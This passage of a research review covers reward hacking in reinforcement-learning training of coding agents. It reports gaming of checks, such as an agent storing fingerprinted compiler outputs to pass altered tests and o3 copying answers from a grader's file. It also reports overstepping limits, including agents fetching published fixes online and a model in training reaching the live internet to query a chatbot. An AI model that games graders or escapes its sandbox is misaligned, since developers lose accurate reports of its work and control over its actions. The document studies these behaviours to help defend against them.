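The lookup table was much harder to foresee. Agents had to write a C compiler in an environment that contained the test programs and a working compiler, which they needed for the final steps of building a program. The designers had expected agents to store answers, so they also graded each compiler on copies of the programs with altered names and spacing. One agent ran the working compiler on all the test programs and stored the outputs under fingerprints that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored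 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

The designers had anticipated the exploit and built a defence against it, but the defence was too weak for this agent. When the programs were altered more deeply, the table missed 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues think only new programs for each build would fix the problem completely.

Closing one loophole could also lead the agents to another. In OpenSWE, a set of bug-repair tasks, the researchers removed the later version history because it contained the published fix. In 24 of 66 attempts audited later, the agents had downloaded the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

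Zarov and colleagues also used coding tasks that Xiaomi had released, and found the solution still in place in 519 of 2,698. A developer who reuses someone else's environments should therefore check them again. Xiaomi's hacking agent may not have cleared these particular tasks, so the figure doesn't show that the agent failed.

### Hardening finished models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how far hardening an environment reduces reward hacking. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In the ordinary version, some of the grader's files are next to the task's files, as in many public benchmarks. The hardened version protects the scoring files, limits what the agent can read, checks each step, and applies stricter rules to the output.

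One task was to find the identifiers of certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file that the grader used, which already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

Across all models and tasks, hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates listed separately for the 13 models average only 4.6%, perhaps because the 6.5% figure covers a different mix of tasks, but the drop is large from either starting figure.

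Thaman tested finished models and didn't train them between the ordinary and hardened environments. Hardening the environment therefore made the models exploit loopholes less often without changing their tendency to do so. The same models should cheat as often as before once back in the ordinary environment.

Hardening the environment before training could still affect a model's tendency to exploit loopholes, because the model would have fewer exploits to learn from. Suppose training compares groups of 16 attempts, and exploits earn reward. If 6.5% of attempts were exploits, about 66% of groups would contain at least one. At 0.8%, about 12% would, so training would have far fewer chances to reinforce exploits but would still have some. The benchmark doesn't test this effect. Better evidence still comes from models trained with the loophole closed, which rarely cheated when it was first opened.

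Models also hacked more when the tasks were harder to do honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. An increase as small as the last one could be chance in a single model, but the pattern across all 13 is convincing. A developer whose probe finds no hacking on easy tasks can therefore infer little about hacking on harder ones.

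### Why clearing an environment once isn't enough

A clean result from a hacking agent depends on how many attempts it made and how capable it was. If it finds a particular exploit with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of missing the exploit in n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a probe of 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. During training, the policy might then make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks with the same weakness, and it would find the exploit about 16 times. Even if a probe of 300 attempts finds no exploit, a developer can be 95% confident only that the probe's success rate is below 1%.

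Training also makes rare successes more common, which a fixed probe can't do. After a policy finds an exploit once in training, it becomes more likely to repeat it, whereas a probe may never use it again.

The probability p also changes as the policy improves. A weak programmer might never think of fingerprinting test programs, or might try it and fail, while a better one could make it work on the first attempt. Training a policy to write better compilers also teaches it some of the skills needed to fake them. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective unless it keeps up with the models. The 13 models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, so the 0.8% is probably too low for the models that developers were training in late 2026.

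A hacking agent sometimes finds exploits that the policy misses. It is told to look for them and starts from a list of known ones, while an ordinary policy spends most of its effort on the task. This is probably why Xiaomi's agent found exploits that hadn't appeared in training. Probing before training is worth doing, but the results apply only to agents about as capable as the one used for probing.

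A one-time hardening step therefore gives less protection as training goes on. Delaying an exploit is still useful, mainly on tasks that the policy can learn to solve honestly. But if developers patch the exploit only after the policy has used it for a while, the policy may return to it later, as the coding model did in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

Developers could keep searching for loopholes as the policy improves by copying it at regular intervals, instructing the copy to look for them, and never training on the copy's attempts. This would give them the information that a permissive phase provides, from an agent as capable as the one they are training, without rewarding the policy for exploits. It would still miss exploits that the policy finds only through many further rounds of training, so developers would have to keep auditing ordinary attempts.

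Another approach is to protect the property that the task depends on instead of blocking each way around it. Zarov and colleagues now check that a program was written from scratch in Rust by inspecting its source code and how it was built. Their earlier defence, which restricted what the program could do while running, had failed without anyone noticing. Generating new test programs follows the same approach, because no stored table can contain them.

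Stricter checks can also reject honest work. Zarov and colleagues recommend measuring how often this happens, because a reward of zero given by mistake discourages whatever the agent did, just as a real failure would.

### When the agent can reach the outside world

A permissive phase does little harm when every exploit stays inside a sandbox. But on 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training on a web-search task gained limited access to the live internet, when it should have been working from a stored copy of the web. It used the access to question a public chatbot.

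OpenAI hadn't planned a permissive phase, since the training run was meant to be offline. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptably low. This one relied on a restriction that a capable agent then got past, so it had the same weakness as an environment that developers have cleared only once.

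The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and that assumption held. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

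The company therefore lost about eleven days of work on those models, though the incident apparently did little harm outside the company. A developer who gave an agent live access early in training to see what it would do would risk such incidents and possibly much worse ones.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's rules for each stage between training and release. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if an alert reports that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try repeatedly to break through the barriers. These models do a similar job to Xiaomi's hacking agent, but they don't stop testing after a clean result.

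OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter during research than after release:

- The models have not yet finished their safety training and reviews.
- Research sometimes uses much larger groups of agents than the public does. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- Agents in training take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

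All three are arguments for starting constrained wherever an exploit could affect the outside world. They say much less about a sealed coding task.

The company has also added a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much shorter than two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time before someone or something gives the order. If most of the September delay came from people deciding what to do, the automatic stop is probably the more important change.

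OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Requiring it at that point, as well as before a run starts, gives developers a chance to correct assumptions that training has proved wrong.

Working offline also has drawbacks, because a search agent has to learn from stored pages and many coding tasks need to download software packages. Zarov and colleagues address this by setting rules for which sites, addresses and types of request each environment allows. The environment can use looser rules while it installs what the task needs, then switch to stricter ones before the agent's first command. The agent keeps the downloads it needs for honest work but can't fetch the published fix from the same sites.

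OpenAI eventually relaxes its restrictions. After a safety review, employees can use a model outside the research sandbox, and it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. This resembles a constrained-first schedule, except that the freedom comes after the main training and depends on test results rather than on a curriculum. Some of these tests check whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and others replay records of real coding work to see how it behaves.

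## Direct tests of training order, and the comparison still missing

Most experiments so far either keep a restriction fixed or follow one policy through a single change. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) come closest to testing order. They trained coding models on the same problems in different orders and recorded when hacking took over. Their data covers 325 reinforcement learning runs with two loopholes and small Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

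In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite the tests by writing its own run_tests() function, as in the workshop benchmark. In the other 20, the model was prompted for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and it could hard-code their answers instead of solving the problem.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Their label for test overwriting is broad enough that a correct solution still counts as a hack if the model's own run_tests() is weaker than the real tests. A model that solves the problem and adds a few checks in good faith might therefore count as hacking.

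### Simulating a run before paying for it

A run with the larger model takes about 49 hours of processor time on an A100, a data-centre chip, so testing many orders is expensive. SimHack is a simulator that predicts the result from a few cheaper runs. It ignores the neural network and keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the next attempt is correct, a hack or something else. It works as follows:

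1. It takes the starting probabilities from attempts by the model before reinforcement learning.
2. At each simulated step, it picks the problems that come next in the chosen order and draws random attempts at each.
3. It scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, as the real training does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, because a model that learns to hack on one problem may also hack more on others. The simulator learns the size of these effects from real runs.

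Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of the larger one. The predictions were off by 11% on average. When they used five real runs of a set-up to predict five others of the same set-up, the error was 24%, so onset varies a lot by chance.

### What changing the order of tasks did

Deng and colleagues compared eight orders of the training problems, with the test-overwriting loophole open throughout. Four were simple: random, easiest problems first, most hack-prone problems first, and most hack-prone problems last. A problem was hack-prone if the model often hacked it before training. They designed the other four by hand to delay hacking, and selected them because the simulator predicted that hacking would start late.

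In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders than with the simple ones, or after nearly twice as many steps. Before onset, models trained with the selected orders also produced honest, correct code slightly more often, a relative gain of 4.7%. But the average for the simple orders includes the easiest-first order, which did badly, so the delay compared with a random order could be smaller.

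Placing the hack-prone problems last loosely resembles a constrained start, because the model meets fewer of them early on. Neither this order nor its reverse delayed hacking as much as the selected orders, and Deng and colleagues do not conclude which of the two is safer. Chance had a particularly large effect when the hack-prone problems came last. The medians of two groups of five runs then differed by about 45% on average, compared with 27% when the hack-prone problems came first and 9% when the easiest problems came first.

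Hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest attempts succeed alongside the hacks. Relative scoring makes this worse, because a successful hack scores higher when fewer other attempts succeed.

This result seems to conflict with the advice from Wong and colleagues, who recommend "curriculum learning or decreasing dataset difficulty" to reduce hacking. But they replaced hard problems with easier ones and didn't test the order. Both results make sense if honest success matters most when the model discovers the exploit. A developer might therefore do better to keep some easy problems in every batch than to put them all at the start.

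*SimHack* provides good evidence that order alone can change when hacking takes over. However, it's only indirect evidence about permissions, since the loophole was open on every problem at every step. Delaying onset also doesn't necessarily produce an honest policy, because a policy whose training stops just before onset could still hack in nearly half of its attempts. The experiments also didn't close the loophole and test what remained.

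### What earlier studies leave out

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have trained the same model in both orders, permissive first and constrained first, and then reopened the loophole. Beigi and colleagues opened, closed and reopened a loophole, and hacking returned within 22 steps, but they report no run that started with the loophole closed and opened it later. *Shallow Beliefs* has the two environments such a test needs, a coding environment with loopholes and a version with all of them patched, but it uses the patched version to train separate control models.

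Research on cost limits contains both orders, in different papers. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a loose limit and tightens it:

limit in epoch e = (η − (η − 1) × min(e, E) / E) × d

The final limit is d, η is the ratio of the first limit to d, and E is the number of epochs over which the limit falls. With η = 2, the limit starts at 2d, reaches 1.5d halfway through and stays at d after epoch E. The paper's main reason for starting with a looser limit is that the network predicting future costs is inaccurate at first, so a strict limit could penalise the agent for harmless actions. Sootla and colleagues instead raise the limit during training, to reduce early violations. Testing both schedules on the same tasks, with the same final limit, would show which concern matters more, but it would still not address loopholes.

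### Four ways to train the same model

To decide between the positions, researchers could train copies of one model in four ways. The test-overwriting environment suits this well because they can close the loophole by always running the real tests. The step counts below are only examples.

| Arm | Steps 1–150 | Steps 151–300 | Steps 301–350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive then tight | Open | Closed | Closed |
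| Tight then permissive | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Tight throughout | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Permissive with penalties | Open, with hacks penalised | Open, with hacks penalised | Closed, no penalty |

All the arms spend the last 50 steps in the same environment. Otherwise, one policy would be tested right after a period of rewarded hacking and another right after a period of honest work. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the tight-then-permissive policy has used the exploit more recently, so researchers should also record how long that policy takes to start hacking when the loophole first opens at step 151.

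After step 350, the researchers would measure how often each policy exploits the loophole when it is open, how many steps it takes to start exploiting in a re-exposure test, and how often it uses a different kind of exploit that was never available in training (transfer).

The exploit rate alone doesn't predict how soon hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. The researchers should also measure how many problems each policy solves honestly, because a policy that can't do anything well might also fail to hack.

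Several training details could spoil the comparison. Deng and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate during each run, as is common. If the re-exposure test continued that schedule, hacking might return slowly just because each update was small, so every arm should start the test with the same fresh schedule. More attempts per problem or a different order of problems can also make hacking start earlier, so both should be the same in every arm.

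The penalty arm should use an exact detector at first, because otherwise a poor result might only reflect the detector's errors. The analysis should also include any permissive-then-tight run in which the model never finds the exploit, since dropping those runs would leave only the models most inclined to hack.

In the runs by Wu and Tang, the models first rewrote tests in ways that failed, gave up, and later found a way that worked. Counting any attempt could therefore place the onset of hacking in that first failed phase. It would be better to count only hacks that earn reward and require their rate to stay above a threshold, such as 25% for two evaluations in a row.

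### What each position predicts

| Arm | Permissive-first | Constrained-first | Signal matters more than order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive then tight | Rarely hacks, and relapses no sooner than tight throughout | Rarely hacks at first, but relapses soonest | About the same as tight then permissive |
| Tight then permissive | Learns the exploit soon after it opens | Learns the exploit late, because honest work already pays | About the same as permissive then tight |
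| Tight throughout | Rarely hacks at first, but learns the exploit quickly in the test | Rarely hacks, and has the latest onset | Rarely hacks at first, but learns the exploit quickly in the test |
| Permissive with penalties | About the same as permissive then tight | Relapses later than permissive then tight, but sooner than tight throughout | Lowest exploit rate, latest onset and least use of the new exploit |

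These are strong versions of the three positions, and the answer could be a mixture. Comparing permissive-then-tight training with tight-throughout training shows whether early freedom does lasting harm. Both policies have trained for 350 steps, so general coding practice can't explain a difference in how fast they start hacking. The experiment that found the 22-step rebound lacked this control.

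The penalty arm tests the third position. If its policy resists the exploit much longer than the tight-throughout arm's policy, then learning that an exploit is unwanted protects a policy better than never encountering it. If the two arms that switch differ greatly, order also matters, though the more recent hacking in one of them could explain part of the gap.

All three positions predict a low initial exploit rate in both the permissive-then-tight and tight-throughout arms, so the re-exposure test matters most for distinguishing the two arms.

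### Planting exploits that a program can count

The transfer test needs at least two kinds of exploit that researchers can open, close and count separately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build them. A wrapper program sits between the agent and a text-based game. It gives the agent a simulated file system, plants exploits in it and checks each action against a fixed rule, so no person or language model has to judge whether the agent cheated.

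In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, one file contains the secret word, and the wrapper records a hack if the agent opens it. Another contains the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug. If the agent guesses fewer than five letters, the game fills in the rest from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

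Roth and colleagues tested 12 finished models in trials of three games each. On average, the models opened a hidden solution in 12.7% of trials and exploited a planted bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast opened solutions in 56.3% of trials but never tampered with its opponent's input. A low rate on one exploit is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, so researchers should compare each trained policy with the original model on the same exploit.

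Roth and colleagues leave training in these environments to future work, but the adaptation looks simple. Researchers could reward the agent for winning, open the loophole by putting the right answer in the hidden file, and close it by putting in a wrong one. The agent could still open the file after the loophole closed, so the wrapper would keep counting attempts that no longer help it win. The source-code bug would appear only in the transfer test.

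The hidden file is a good choice for the training exploit because it reliably helped the models win, while some of the planted bugs didn't. Researchers can also adjust how hard the file is to reach. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues used six levels, from telling the agent where the file was to encrypting it and placing it among many decoys. Models hacked less as the file became harder to reach.

The automatic count may wrongly include agents that open a file out of curiosity, which the standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting a hack only when the agent opens the file and then submits the answer in it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, avoids the ambiguity with a simpler exploit, in which the model earns reward for including an arbitrary word such as "silver" in its writing. But using a rewarded word isn't much like tampering with tests, so the result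 might not carry over.

There is some reason to expect transfer. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models trained on examples of harmless hacks later exploited new reward functions and cheated at chess by altering the game's environment.

Other models may not learn to hack at all in the time available. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes failing to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, despite trying several training formats and mixes of exploits. A small pilot should therefore check that the chosen model finds the exploit during the open phase. If it doesn't, all four arms could look equally honest.

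Very low exploit rates are also hard to compare. If two policies each hack zero times in 1,000 attempts, one might still be a hundred times more likely to hack than the other. EleutherAI has tested a way to estimate such rates before any hack appears. Researchers start the model's reasoning with text that makes hacking more likely, measure how often it hacks, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. This method could distinguish policies that an ordinary test can't, though the estimate depends on finding the kinds of reasoning that lead to hacks.

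If the arms differ, researchers will also want to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying this method to each phase might show whether closing the loophole actively reduces hacking or only stops rewarding it.

### How many runs it would take

A standard rule of thumb for comparing two averages is

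runs per arm = 16 × s² / D²

where s is the typical spread (standard deviation) between repeated runs and D is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With a spread of 30 steps and a difference of 40,

16 × 30² / 40² = 9

so the four arms need 36 runs in total. A difference of 40 steps is a reasonable target, since it is about the gap between the 22-step rebound and the lower estimate, 61 steps, for a model that had never hacked.

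Nine runs may be too few. The rule slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small, and testing three pairs of arms with a suitably stricter threshold raises it to about 12. The spread could also be larger than 30 steps. If onsets roughly follow a bell curve, the 24% error between groups of five runs in *SimHack* implies a spread of about 40% of the median. For a median onset of 100 steps, the spread would be 40 steps, which would require 16 runs per arm.

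Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting, while *Shallow Beliefs* used four or five. With five runs and a spread of 30 steps, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 54 steps or more.

Some runs may never reach onset during the re-exposure test. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for these runs, which works for a median if most runs reach onset. An average computed this way would understate how long the most resistant policies lasted before onset. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, treats these runs as having no onset up to the last step.

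A well-funded research group could afford the experiment. If each step took the average processor time for the larger model in *SimHack*, a run with 350 training steps and a 200-step re-exposure test would take about 140 processor hours. Thirty-six runs would take about 5,000 hours, and 64 runs about 9,000, roughly what Deng and colleagues used for their whole data set.
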